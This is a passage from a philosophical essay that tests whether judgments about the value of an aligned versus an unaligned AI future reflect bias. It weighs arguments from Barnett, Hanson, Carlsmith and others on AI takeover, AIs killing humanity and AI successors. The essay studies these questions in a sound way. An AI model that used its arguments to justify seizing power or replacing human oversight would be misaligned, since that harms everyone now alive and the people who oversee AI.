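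These figures depend on a simplified model. Nobody knows the correlation between human and impartial value, and possible targets for AI aren't random draws from a bell curve. A common cause could also make the two standards agree. If a few possible futures contained a million times as many happy beings as the rest, and humans cared about happiness in proportion to its amount, those futures might rank highest by both standards. But most people don't seem to care about happiness in proportion to its amount, so defenders would have to show that people would come to do so on reflection. A simpler common cause could support the claim about two options. An AI that kills eight billion people because they are in its way has harmed everyone now alive, and has also given us some reason to doubt that it cares about other minds in general.

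People may also disagree about which targets are real options. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested aiming AI at impartial value directly, but expected this to be harder and to need more time. One reply was that human values are a decent approximation to impartial value compared with values drawn from all possible values. This may be true, but it only compares human values with a random alternative, and the proposal was to use a target chosen because it was better.

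Lewis also argues that if Eleanor cares about human welfare, she should usually look directly for whatever improves it rather than start from what is good for the arts. He allows an exception for things so hard to estimate directly that a substitute measure gives better results. Impartial value may well be one of these, because people disagree about what it consists of and a small team that tried to write it down could make a terrible mistake. That would be a good reason to use human values as a practical target, but it wouldn't make them the best possible target.

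### Beliefs that should have changed

When people change their minds about something important, their closely related beliefs should usually change too, and Lewis finds it suspicious when they don't. For example, someone who has spent years raising money for global poverty charities might become convinced that the distant future matters far more than the present, and then conclude that those same charities are also the best way to improve the distant future. Lewis admits he has made such arguments himself, and doubts that his decision to stay in medicine was based on the merits.

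In a 2025 essay, Barnett accuses people who want to delay AI of something similar. They often begin with an argument about extinction that works well for asteroids. If an asteroid kills everyone, trillions of future lives never happen, whereas slowing progress for ten years only delays those lives a little. So even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. But after an AI takeover, the AIs might build a civilization across the galaxy. Barnett thinks many people have applied the asteroid argument to AI without asking how much of the same loss a takeover would cause.

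To apply this check, we can ask someone whether an AI takeover would lose less value than an asteroid strike and, if she says no, whether she can explain why. A common explanation is that the AI civilization might be worth very little, because its members would feel nothing or would want worthless things. If that is true, the two disasters are about equally bad, and she didn't need to change her belief.

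Her belief about delay may not need to change much even if the AI civilization would be worth a lot. Suppose a human-run future is worth 100, an empty galaxy is worth 0, and an AI-run future is worth *v*. Reducing the risk of an asteroid strike by one percentage point is worth 1, and reducing the risk of an AI takeover by the same amount is worth (100 − *v*)/100. Suppose the future lasts a billion years, so that a ten-year delay loses about a hundred-millionth of its value, or 0.000001 on this scale.

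| Value of the AI-run future (*v*) | Gain from one point less takeover risk | Gain divided by cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 950,000 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | −0.10 | −100,000 |

For a total utilitarian, the case for delay is still strong at *v* = 90 but fails at *v* = 100. So it hardly matters how much the AI civilization would be worth, as long as it would be worth less than the human one.

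This makes the calculation very sensitive to bias. A researcher whose honest estimate of *v* would be 100 needs only to lower it to 90 to conclude that the benefit of delay is a hundred thousand times the loss it causes. A critic could as easily raise it to 110 and conclude that preventing a takeover does enormous harm. Estimates of *v* are far too rough for anyone to notice a bias of that size. When *v* is thought to be near 100, it may be more sensible to admit that the impartial argument is close to useless and decide about delay on other grounds, such as how it would affect people now alive.

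Barnett says he has found very few articles in effective altruism that argue AIs won't be conscious and use this as a reason for delay, or that carefully argue AIs will be less utilitarian than humans. If he's right, many people kept the asteroid argument's conclusion with little written argument for applying it to AI. But this is one critic's impression from his own reading, not a systematic search.

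There is also an innocent explanation. Yudkowsky was already arguing in 2009 that a future without human values would be almost worthless, and Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs would make good successors. Someone who accepted the fragility of value before she thought about delaying AI had no belief to update, because she had always considered a takeover about as bad as human extinction by asteroid. If she has since given up the fragility thesis, the check applies to her again, and she needs another reason to think the AI civilization would be worth less, such as Yudkowsky's more recent view that current training methods are too crude to get anywhere near human values.

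### Where people stopped looking

People often stop investigating once they have an answer they like. Lewis describes how this happens with charities. Someone argues that helping animals now might make people kinder in future, adds that direct attempts to improve the distant future are very speculative, and looks no further. But the effect of today's animal charities on the distant future is speculative too, and the argument works only if it is less speculative than the effect of direct attempts. People who argue this way also don't usually ask which animal charities would do most for the future, although that should now be their main concern.

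A researcher making the argument for aligned AI can easily stop just after imagining a galaxy full of paperclips, because the conclusion already seems obvious and is welcome. That leaves open how much of a galaxy humans would devote to impartial good, whether unaligned AIs might include some altruists, and whether humans would give up control if they learned that they should. A researcher who has spent far longer examining the paperclip outcome than the human one has probably stopped too early.

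There's some evidence that the field did stop early. In the discussion under Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the critic who stressed deliberate altruism listed questions that the answer depends on, including how far thoughtful people's values would converge after very long reflection, and what preferences an AI would have, given that its training had produced one able to seize power. The critic had arguments for preferring human control but didn't detail them there, and didn't think writing them up was urgent, though the lack of a written case was embarrassing for the field. The critic had begun by admitting that working in the area might have biased them, partly because people are reluctant to abandon something they have invested a lot in.

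This doesn't prove motivated stopping, because the critic may be right that the work isn't urgent. An AI takeover that kills everyone is worth preventing whatever the answer is, so a busy researcher could reasonably work on something else. She has less of an excuse if she also uses the value of the galaxy to persuade donors, or to argue that AI safety matters more than curing malaria. The critic also offered to arrange a conversation for anyone whose decision to work on AI safety depended on the question, which we wouldn't expect from someone trying to avoid it.

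Another innocent explanation comes from a commenter on Lewis's essay who ran an organisation that encourages people to give to charity. People assumed that she considered extreme poverty the most important cause and kept asking her to defend that view, although she was deeply uncertain about it. Her audience could easily have thought she was rationalizing. Alignment researchers may be in a similar position when conference organisers ask them to make the case for their work. But the commenter also thought that people who keep defending a view tend to absorb it, so someone who starts out defending a view on request may end up rationalizing it.

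Since then, Carlsmith has asked whether the fragility argument would make other humans as frightening as AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill have found the view that humans would converge with each other, but not with AIs, less plausible than its two main rivals. Both points are inconvenient for people worried about AI takeover to raise in public, and they count against the idea that everyone in the field stops reasoning once they reach an answer that suits them.

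### Which idea a person met first

Two people who have read the same arguments should reach roughly the same conclusion, whatever order they read them in. Lewis suggests comparing people who loved opera before they started thinking about human welfare with people who came to love it afterwards. If the first group is much more likely to believe that opera is best for welfare, something other than the arguments is probably influencing at least one group.

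For the convergence claim, we would compare people who were already working on AI risk when they first thought seriously about impartial ethics with people who came to AI from utilitarian philosophy or animal advocacy. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. Yudkowsky's move from an external morality to human standards is suggestive but limited evidence. He didn't start with the comfortable view, but he did move towards it, which a critic could cite as a sign of motivated reasoning.

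A more basic limitation of the check is that the researcher and everyone who disagrees with her wanted to stay alive long before they read any philosophy. Comparing reading order therefore cannot find a group of people who encountered impartial ethics before they wanted to survive. It can show the influence of commitments people acquired later, such as a career or a circle of friends, and perhaps of having children.

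An experiment would help rule out differences between the groups other than order. Researchers could give a few hundred people the same two essays, one arguing that slightly wrong values would ruin the future and one arguing that AIs trained on human writing would probably share many human values. Half would read them in one order and half in the other, and everyone would estimate how good a future run by unaligned AI would be. If the order made a large difference, we should trust such estimates less. But that wouldn't prove that people's wishes caused the difference, because the order of the boxcar puzzles swayed philosophers who had no stake in them.

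### Patterns across many people

You usually can't tell whether one person is biased, but it may be easier with a few hundred people. If nearly everyone who was already committed to opera concludes that it is best for human welfare, and hardly anyone else does, Eleanor has better evidence of bias than Oliver's conversation alone could give her.

A survey could test for motivated reasoning by asking people whether a future with aligned AI would be better from an impartial perspective, and recording their age, their job, whether they have children and what they have read. If wishful thinking affects their answers, people with the most to lose from an AI takeover should accept the claim more often than equally well-read people with less to lose. The EA Survey didn't include this question, and its finding about digital minds is evidence only against the idea that people have a crude prejudice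 against machines.

Even a strong pattern would have an innocent explanation, since insiders may know more. Opera lovers presumably understand what opera does for people, and alignment researchers understand AI better than most of the public does. Lewis suggests testing whether insiders are better than outsiders at predicting related things that we can check. Neither side has a long record of such predictions. Barnett expected AIs trained on human writing to have recognisably human values, and so far the evidence fits this fairly well, although it comes from systems whose alignment has partly succeeded. Dated predictions from defenders about the values of systems trained in the next few years would be useful.

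Lewis also considers whether the direction in which people change their minds shows which cause the arguments favour. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to the distant future than the other way, and that those who cared about the distant future were on the whole better informed. But the same pattern would appear even if the arguments favoured poverty, because poverty is a much better-known cause. Nearly everyone hears about it first, and only fairly well-informed people ever hear about the alternative.

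Most people grow up thinking that humans matter most, and only a few come across the idea that an AI civilization might be equally valuable. So even if many thoughtful people moved from the first view to the second and hardly anyone moved back, that would be only weak evidence that Barnett is right.

### The same checks on the critics

Barnett's main conclusion about impartial value doesn't look very suspicious as a case of convergence, because he doesn't pick one option as best by every standard. In the 2024 essay, he calls alignment work plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian and more clearly beneficial on two other moral views. His wider position is more convenient. Fast progress in AI might save his life, would help other people now alive, and on his view might make the universe no worse. Lewis would presumably want to know whether a common cause explains this. Barnett could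 answer that very capable AI would speed up medicine and would also be capable of building a valuable civilization. But the same capability would make a takeover possible, so it can't explain why the harm should be small.

Barnett may also have failed to adjust his other beliefs to fit his low expectations of humans. His critic thought that someone with those expectations should campaign for a carefully chosen AI successor, but Barnett's essays mostly argue against long delays. The innocent explanation is that he isn't purely a utilitarian. He says that he cares especially about his family, friends and other people now alive, and takes an impartial view mainly of those who don't yet exist. A person with those priorities might reasonably care more about medicine in the next twenty years than about the best use of distant stars.

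Barnett is more vulnerable to the charge of stopping early. He argues that unaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than humans, that this isn't particularly unlikely, and that without good evidence either way we should suspend judgment. But showing that something could happen doesn't show how likely it is, and his critic thought people could make much more specific guesses about AI preferences by studying how training works. Someone who hopes AI will arrive soon has a motive to stop at equal ignorance in both directions. Elsewhere Barnett goes well beyond suspending judgment. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he describes what he sees as the movement's preference for human values over AI values as "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". A defender of that preference who called the opposite view baseless on the same evidence would deserve the same complaint.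 In Barnett's defense, a critic who says that an argument lacks a premise doesn't have to supply it.

One of his calculations shows how much a conclusion can depend on where the reasoning stops. In a discussion about pausing AI, he supposed that a ten-year pause would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, for a total of 680 million, or some 8.3% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the pause looks far worse than no pause. But the calculation assumes that AI would otherwise have saved all of those people, including those who would have died in the first year. The 2% came from an old post by his opponent, who explained that he had meant it as a defensible lower bound and that he expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. Over ten years, that would be a reduction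 of more than 10 percentage points, which is greater than the 8.3% who would die during the pause, so the calculation would favor pausing.

Nobody seems to have collected evidence about reading order or population patterns among the critics either. It would help to know whether they are unusually likely to work at AI companies, to hope for medical immortality, or to have come to the subject through animal advocacy. The last group would be especially informative, because animal advocates have a reason to distrust human rule that is unrelated to wanting AI to arrive quickly.

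## Checking the argument by changing who benefits

Animal advocates are informative because they judge the same argument with different loyalties. A substitution test tries to get a similar result from one person, by changing who benefits from the argument instead of who judges it. For example, a manager who forgave a friend's late report because his child was ill can ask whether she would have forgiven someone she disliked for the same reason. For the convergence claim, the procedure has four steps:

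1. List the facts that the argument treats as morally relevant, such as how many minds a future contains, what they feel and what they want.
2. Replace the group that benefits with another group, and leave those facts unchanged.
3. Run the argument again.
4. If the verdict changes, ask for a reason that doesn't depend on who the group is, and check that the person accepts the same reason in other cases.

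The second step is hard because changing the group usually changes the facts too. Let V(x, g) be the value someone gives to a future with facts x and group g in charge. Let h be the facts she expects if humans are in charge, and a the facts she expects if unaligned AIs are. Her preference for the human future then splits into two parts:

V(h, humans) − V(a, AIs) = [V(h, humans) − V(a, humans)] + [V(a, humans) − V(a, AIs)]

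The first bracket is the effect of the facts, and the second is the effect of the group alone, which is the only part that is partiality. Suppose the imaginary researcher gives the human future 30 points and the AI future 5. She then scores a third future, in which humans feel and want exactly what she expects the AIs to feel and want. If she gives it 8 points, the facts account for 22 points of the 25-point gap and partiality accounts for 3. If she gives it 28, the facts account for 2 points and partiality accounts for 23.

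But she may not know what she would say. The students who imagined having a library fine waived predicted the opposite of how students in that position actually judged the librarian. Showing different versions to different people, without letting them know that another version exists, would be more reliable.

### North American values

In the comments under his 2025 essay on delaying AI, Barnett suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see whether the usual arguments then seem to favour an arbitrary group. He was answering a critic who said AIs probably won't care about the same things as humans, so the universe will be worse "by our lights" if they control it.

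With Barnett's replacement, the argument is that people from other continents probably won't care about the same things as North Americans, so a universe they control will be worse by North American standards. This sounds parochial partly because the premise is false. People in Lagos and Toronto both feel pain, love their children and dislike being bored. The critic thinks AIs will have much less in common with us. He told Barnett that shared genes and culture tie each human generation's values to the next more reliably than anything is likely to tie AI values to ours. If he's right, the replacement changes a relevant fact, so the absurd result doesn't show that the original argument is biased.

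We can repair the test by imagining that North Americans face a people who share almost none of their values. Then the premise is true, and North Americans have a good reason to expect a future that is worse by their own values. But they still have no argument that it would be worse impartially. The test therefore catches people who go from "worse by our values" to "worse impartially" without arguing for the step. It doesn't catch the critic himself, who said that caring about anything but human values made no sense to him and so never claimed to be impartial in Barnett's sense.

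Another commenter asked why Barnett's own position wasn't arbitrary, since he excludes rocks and plants. Barnett answered that rocks and plants have no well-being or preferences, which utilitarians have traditionally thought necessary for mattering morally, but he agreed that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. A substitution test can check whether someone consistently applies the moral criteria she says she accepts, but it can't determine which criteria are right.

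### Descendants with different values

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a substitute that is harder to dismiss. After recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of their disagreements is that some people "other" AIs more, that is, treat AIs as a rival group.

Hanson substitutes future humans for future AIs. Values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks reason had only a modest influence on those changes. Even without AI, he expects our descendants to have very different values and ways of thinking, to become more capable than we are, and to take over our positions of power. Some might deceive older generations or violently seize their property. He asks why we should worry more about AIs doing these things than about humans doing them.

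Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge roughly as follows:

1. People who worry about AI are much more afraid of future AIs than of future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

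Nearly everything depends on the second step. Carlsmith answers that some differences do warrant fear. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain a lot of power, parents are right to fear him, although people have very often mistaken harmless strangers for dangerous ones. Carlsmith adds that even moral views that condemn prejudice rely on differences. We need to explain why people may own laptops but not slaves, and the explanation will mention something slaves have and laptops lack. He also points out that people such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare and don't mind that AIs are made of silicon.

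Hanson has two arguments for the second step. One is that AIs will resemble us more than people fear, because companies will build them to fill human jobs, and because laws and competition will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued this well enough. An AI can do an accountant's job without having an accountant's values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power.

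The other argument is that future humans will resemble us less than people expect. Carlsmith takes this more seriously, but he doesn't think it is a reason to relax about AI. If our descendants' values would make the future worthless to us even after we had understood and reflected on them, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to influence those descendants too. This makes him uncomfortable, because trying to control what later generations value looks like tyranny.

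People often answer that we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. If we somehow created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. He thinks it's better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Perhaps Aristotle would be pleased that people had abolished slavery if he heard the arguments against it. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with such changes.

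Hanson's evidence that partiality explains the disagreement is that certain opinions tend to go together. The people most partial to humans also expect human values to change slowly and stay within bounds, expect AIs to be selfish and deceptive, and put a lower value on AI experiences. He says these correlations would otherwise be puzzling, though he accepts that seeing differences can cause partiality as well as result from it. But a single factual belief could produce the same pattern. A reader suggested that many of the people Hanson talked to don't expect AIs to have unfamiliar values, because they don't expect AIs to have values at all. They imagine a future of automated factories making self-driving Teslas for nobody, with no one in it to be prejudiced against. Someone who believes this will naturally hold most of the other opinions too.

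Hanson also says that people who feel partial to humans tend to see AIs as all alike and likely to act together, which is a common mistake about outsiders. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of clever people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else. They don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side, and each new person they told about such a plan might expose it. So if the researcher imagines "the AIs" seizing the galaxy together, she can replace them with "the clever people" and see whether the story still makes sense. If it doesn't, she may still have a good reason to believe it about AIs, since a million copies of one AI could have more in common than a million clever people. But she needs evidence that the copies would cooperate, and that other companies' AIs would join them.

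We could apply Hanson's test to her view of the galaxy by asking her to imagine human descendants whose values are just as far from hers as she expects AI values to be, and to assume that both the descendants and the AIs are conscious. If she would still much rather leave the galaxy to the descendants, her reason seems to be ancestry. If she would be equally unhappy with both, Hanson's charge doesn't apply to her, although she may have to worry about human descendants as well as AI.

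### A human dictator in place of an AI

A more immediate substitute is a living person who takes over the world. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) argues that even a bad ruler would probably create a good future if he no longer had to fight for power and could become wiser and learn anything he wanted. On this view, much of dictators' cruelty comes from what they must do to stay in power, and they also have friends, people they love and an ordinary human sense of beauty. The essay also argues that their values after reflection would be far better than those a present-day language model would develop on its own, and that people exaggerate how evil foreign leaders are.

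Several readers disagreed. One thought that many people enjoy having others at their mercy, and that giving Putin control of superhuman AI would be worse in expectation than extinction. The same reader worried that a selfish ruler might leave most of the universe unused and keep only a small population to terrorize, in which case there wouldn't be a vast number of happy lives elsewhere to outweigh the misery. The essay's author replied that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos.

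The essay tries to correct a group bias, the habit of thinking the worst of foreign leaders, but the same bias could affect how people see AIs. The essay gives human rulers the benefit of the doubt and mostly assumes that an AI's reflection would lead somewhere much worse. That may be correct, since a dictator has a human brain and a language model doesn't. But then evidence about AI has to justify the different treatment, and the essay offers little.

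A fair comparison between a human and an AI in power must also account for how each got there. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, where misaligned AIs are ones that "end up egregiously going against the intentions of their developer". An AI that has taken over is therefore likely to have worse values than a typical AI, but if a human has seized the world, that is also evidence that his values are worse than a typical person's.

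Comments on a reply, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, discuss how much it tells us. One commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the figure for someone who ended up as a god-emperor might be about 10%. We get nearly the same figure if sadists are ten times as likely as others to seize power:

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

Another commenter doubted that sadists have such an advantage. Rising to power may require being willing to hurt people, but not enjoying it, just as baseball players have to run but don't necessarily love running. People who enjoy hurting others may also get a bad reputation and find it hard to keep allies.

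The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose half of all advanced AIs would create a good future and half a worthless one, and the second kind are nine times as likely to seize power. Then the second kind would carry out 90% of takeovers. These numbers are invented, but they show how easily someone can bias the comparison. If the researcher compares an average human with an AI that has killed its makers, she has allowed for selection only among AIs. A critic who compares Putin with a typical helpful chatbot makes the opposite mistake, because he ignores which AIs are likely to seize power.

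She can remove most of this difficulty by keeping the ruler's character the same. She could imagine a human ruler who is indifferent to suffering and wants only to cover planets with monuments to himself, and an AI that wants the same monuments. If she thinks the human's galaxy would be better, even though both galaxies would contain the same monuments and the same minds, she is judging them by who built them.

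### Whether the present happens to be best

Some people prefer whatever already exists. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this status quo bias when it makes someone wrongly judge one option better than another. They describe a survey of California electricity customers, some with much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

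The reversal test applies to people who think changing something in one direction would be bad. If they think changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they must explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one. Bostrom and Ord apply this test to people who oppose raising human intelligence and would also oppose lowering it.

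Suppose somebody says that present human values are the best possible target for AI. We can ask her whether it would be worse if people cared slightly more about animals, and whether it would be worse if they cared slightly less. If she says yes to both, she has to explain why people already care exactly the right amount. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution can sometimes explain such a coincidence, as with the size of the human heart relative to the body. But evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which gives us no reason to expect exactly the right concern for chickens. Most defenders of the convergence claim would agree that more concern would be better. They then have to stop claiming that present values are the best target and rely on what people would want after reflection.

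The test also applies to values that change over time. The researcher might not want to bring back the values of 1700, and she might dread the values that Hanson expects in 2300. If so, she seems to think that human values are at their best around her own lifetime. This is easy to explain, because she is judging all three periods by today's values, which naturally do well by their own standard. But it also makes her judgment poor evidence about which period's values are best impartially.

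If she answers that any change would be disruptive, we can use Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, the double reversal test. Suppose a virus made everyone care slightly less about animals, and people offset this with a school programme whose effects turned out to be permanent. Years later the virus disappears, and concern for animals begins to rise above its old level. If she wouldn't try to stop the rise, she apparently thinks the higher level is better and objected only to the disruption of reaching it.

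The test is much less useful for comparing aligned with unaligned AI. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Replacing humanity is about as large a change as anyone could propose. It also isn't clear what the opposite change would be, because AIs control almost nothing now and we can't give them much less. And if the AIs killed everyone, eight billion people would die, which is a good reason to oppose the transition even for someone with no fondness for the status quo.

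### Judging without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. A selfish person behind the veil doesn't know which person she is, so she can't favour herself and has to consider everyone as a possible beneficiary.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested whether imagining the veil changes people's later moral judgments. In one case, a version of the boxcar puzzle, pushing a man off a footbridge would save five others. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, so pushing gave them a five-in-six chance of living. They were then more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary version than participants who hadn't done the exercise. The researchers found similar effects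 with a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities and a policy for self-driving cars.

The car study had an especially good control. In its scenario, a car could save nine pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. One group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, as the veil requires. The other imagined a nine-in-ten chance, which takes the same arithmetic and perspective-taking but isn't impartial. The first group was more likely to approve of saving the nine, so the effect seems to come from impartiality and not merely from thinking harder.

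*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing for bias, because some participants resembled the people who would lose. Participants imagined a hospital with one ventilator left during the COVID-19 pandemic, where a 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old. Whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. The second of the paper's two studies analysed answers from 1,256 people. The table gives the share in each age group who thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

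| Age of participant | No exercise | After imagining the veil |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups, which is what we would expect if it reduced bias. If it had made everyone more favourable to saving the young, the youngest group should have changed its answers too. But only 37 people over 60 did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. When the researchers included those who had failed, the figure for the oldest group after the exercise was 55%. People also didn't entirely set aside their own age. When asked what they would selfishly want behind the veil, 83% of the youngest group chose the younger patient, compared with 62% of the oldest.

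The veil doesn't settle which impartial standard to use, so a total utilitarian and a prioritarian can both use it and still disagree about the galaxy. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether an AI assistant helping a group harvest trees should help whoever was worst off or collect as many trees as possible. In four of five studies, people who didn't know their own position were more likely to choose helping the worst off. In the fifth, where the rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B", there was no clear effect. The veil therefore led people towards the largest total in the hospital case but away from it in the tree-harvesting case.

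A bigger difficulty for the convergence claim is deciding who you might turn out to be. In the experiments, the researchers chose the possible people in advance, as with the six people at the footbridge. The choice is harder when the two futures contain different minds. Suppose that in the human future, the eight billion people now alive have lives worth 80 each, and a trillion later minds have lives worth 50. In the AI future, the same eight billion die early, with lives worth 10, but three trillion later minds have lives worth 40.

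| Who you might be | Human future | AI future |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive now | 80 | 10 |
| Anyone who exists in the future you choose | 50 | 40 |
| Anyone who exists in either future, counting non-existence as 0 | 13 | 30 |

The human future wins on the first two versions and the AI future wins on the third, although neither future has changed. The second version gives the average view and the third gives the total view, so choosing the possible occupants brings back the disagreement that the veil was meant to avoid.

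Even with the third version, she must decide whether she could be a machine. If she gives the AIs in this example less than about a 42% chance of feeling anything, but assumes that the later minds in the human future certainly feel something, the human future again comes out better. The veil can stop her from favouring herself among the possible occupants, but she decides who those occupants are before she uses it.

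### When nobody knows what the AIs would want

We know much less about AI values than about human ones, but that isn't enough to justify a lower estimate of an AI future's value. Defenders of the convergence claim often cite this difference to argue that substitution tests are unfair. Suppose a human future is certain to be worth 30, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 60. Both are worth 30 on average. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that uncertainty about human enhancement favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

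To get beyond Barnett's suspended judgment, defenders need a reason to think that unfamiliar values are probably bad, not just unfamiliar. The fragility thesis would provide one, though it may also apply to other humans' values. The value of waiting is a reason to keep the option open, but it doesn't show which future is better.

A fair test would compare the AIs with humans whose values are equally unknown. This is difficult because we can infer something about a group's values just from knowing that its members are human. Even if they have lived out of contact for fifty thousand years, we can still guess that they feel pain, look after their children and enjoy company. The researcher can therefore reasonably trust them more than an AI she knows nothing about. To make the comparison fair, we would have to tell her so much about both groups that knowing which one was human added nothing.

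An experiment could come fairly close to changing only who benefits. Two hundred people could read the same long description of a civilization spread across the galaxy, including what its members feel, how they spend their time and how they treat weaker beings. Half would be told that its founders were descended from humans, and half that the founders were AIs who carried on after a natural plague killed everyone, so the AIs weren't to blame. Everyone would rate the civilization's value and how happy they thought its members were. If people rated the AI version lower even when they believed its members were just as happy, that would be good evidence of partiality. If they rated it lower only because they doubted the happiness, the result would be harder to interpret. They might have sensible doubts about machine consciousness, or their doubts might be motivated, like those of the meat-eaters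 who saw less of a mind in an animal that was about to be slaughtered.

### The same substitutions for critics

Critics should also be willing to replace the AIs with humans. They could imagine a secretive movement, whose aims nobody outside it knows, that plans to kill everyone else and settle the galaxy with its own descendants. A critic who says we should suspend judgment about a galaxy run by unaligned AIs ought to consider suspending judgment about one run by this movement's descendants.

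Barnett could consistently do so, since his special concern is for people who already exist and not for humans in general. But many people would infer that a movement willing to kill eight billion people has terrible values and would probably build a terrible civilization. A critic who draws that conclusion about the movement needs a reason not to draw it about AIs that did the same thing. The critic might say that an AI trained on the writing of all humanity would have more representative values than a single sect. That difference is relevant, but killing everyone would suggest that the AI's values weren't very representative either, despite its training.

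This also makes one of Barnett's comparisons less persuasive. He compares replacement by AIs to the ordinary succession of generations, since in both cases everyone now alive eventually dies and others take over. But children don't usually take over by killing their parents, so the next generation is a reasonable substitute only for AIs that inherit the world peacefully. The violent revolution by descendants that Hanson imagines is a better substitute for AIs that seize it. Hanson's trust in law and competition needs a similar check. If the newcomers were a foreign army stronger than all others combined, few people would rely on property law to restrain it.

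Barnett has also used a substitution that changes too much at once. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans take over. He expects most people to prefer the first, and concludes that they don't care very much about preserving the species. They probably would prefer it, but the scenarios also differ in how well eight billion people live for the rest of their lives. His example shows that most people care more about that than about the species. To measure how much they care about the species, he should give people the same hundred years in both scenarios and change only who comes next.

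We can also vary age. Barnett's opponent in the discussion about pausing AI said that slowing AI down was very much in his selfish interest because he was in his mid-twenties, and that he would be a lot more opposed if he expected to die of old age within five years. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45, which was comparable to Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the next twenty years. He then asked whether his opponent had any old relatives he cared about. Both men were openly discussing what would be good for particular people, so their answers could reasonably depend on age. But if either man would also change his estimate of the impartial value of an AI civilization if he learned he was eighty, he would need to explain why his age was relevant.

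## What follows if bias is found

Suppose the researcher fails one of these tests: she scores a galaxy far lower if AIs run it than if humans with exactly the same feelings and wishes do, and she can't give a reason for the difference. Humans with aligned AI might still create the better future, and concluding otherwise from her bias alone would be the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene is a ring, even though he said he got the idea while dozing by a fire and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth.

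Her bias can still matter to other people, depending on whether they are relying on her word or on an argument they can check.

### Discounting a biased advocate

Imagine a listener who gives some claim a probability of 0.5 and then hears an advocate argue for it. He thinks she would do so with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, his probability should rise to

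(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

He then learns that she badly wants the claim to be true, and would have argued for it with probability 0.6 even if it were false. Replacing 0.2 with 0.6 lowers his probability for the claim to 0.60. Her testimony is still evidence for the claim, but much weaker evidence. If she would have argued for the claim just as readily whether or not it was true, he should go back to 0.5, but her bias alone never gives him a reason to go below that.

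If a critic with an equally strong bias then argues for the opposite conclusion, the two testimonies cancel out and the listener's credence returns to 0.5. Ten independent advocates like the biased one would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.98, but ten who want the same conclusion to be true and read each other's essays may raise it little more than one would.

Concessions, however, are stronger evidence when they go against the advocate's bias. Suppose a biased advocate would argue for the claim with probability 0.98 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. If she declines to argue for it, the listener's probability that it is true should fall to about 0.05. If the unbiased advocate declined, it would fall only to 0.11. This is a reason to give extra weight to Carlsmith's doubts about the fragility argument, since he worries about AI takeover himself, and to Barnett's admission that an AI could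 learn human concepts without adopting human preferences.

None of this applies to an argument the listener can check for himself. A valid proof is valid even if the mathematician has a stake in the theorem. The argument for aligned AI can only be partly checked this way. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the toy model, but when the researcher says that ordinary activity is worth only 0.001 as much as deliberate altruism, most listeners have to rely on somebody's judgment. Even an argument in which every step is sound can mislead by omission. If the researcher knows five good considerations on each side and presents only the five on her side, the listener can verify everything she tells him and still end up too confident.

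### When the biased person is oneself

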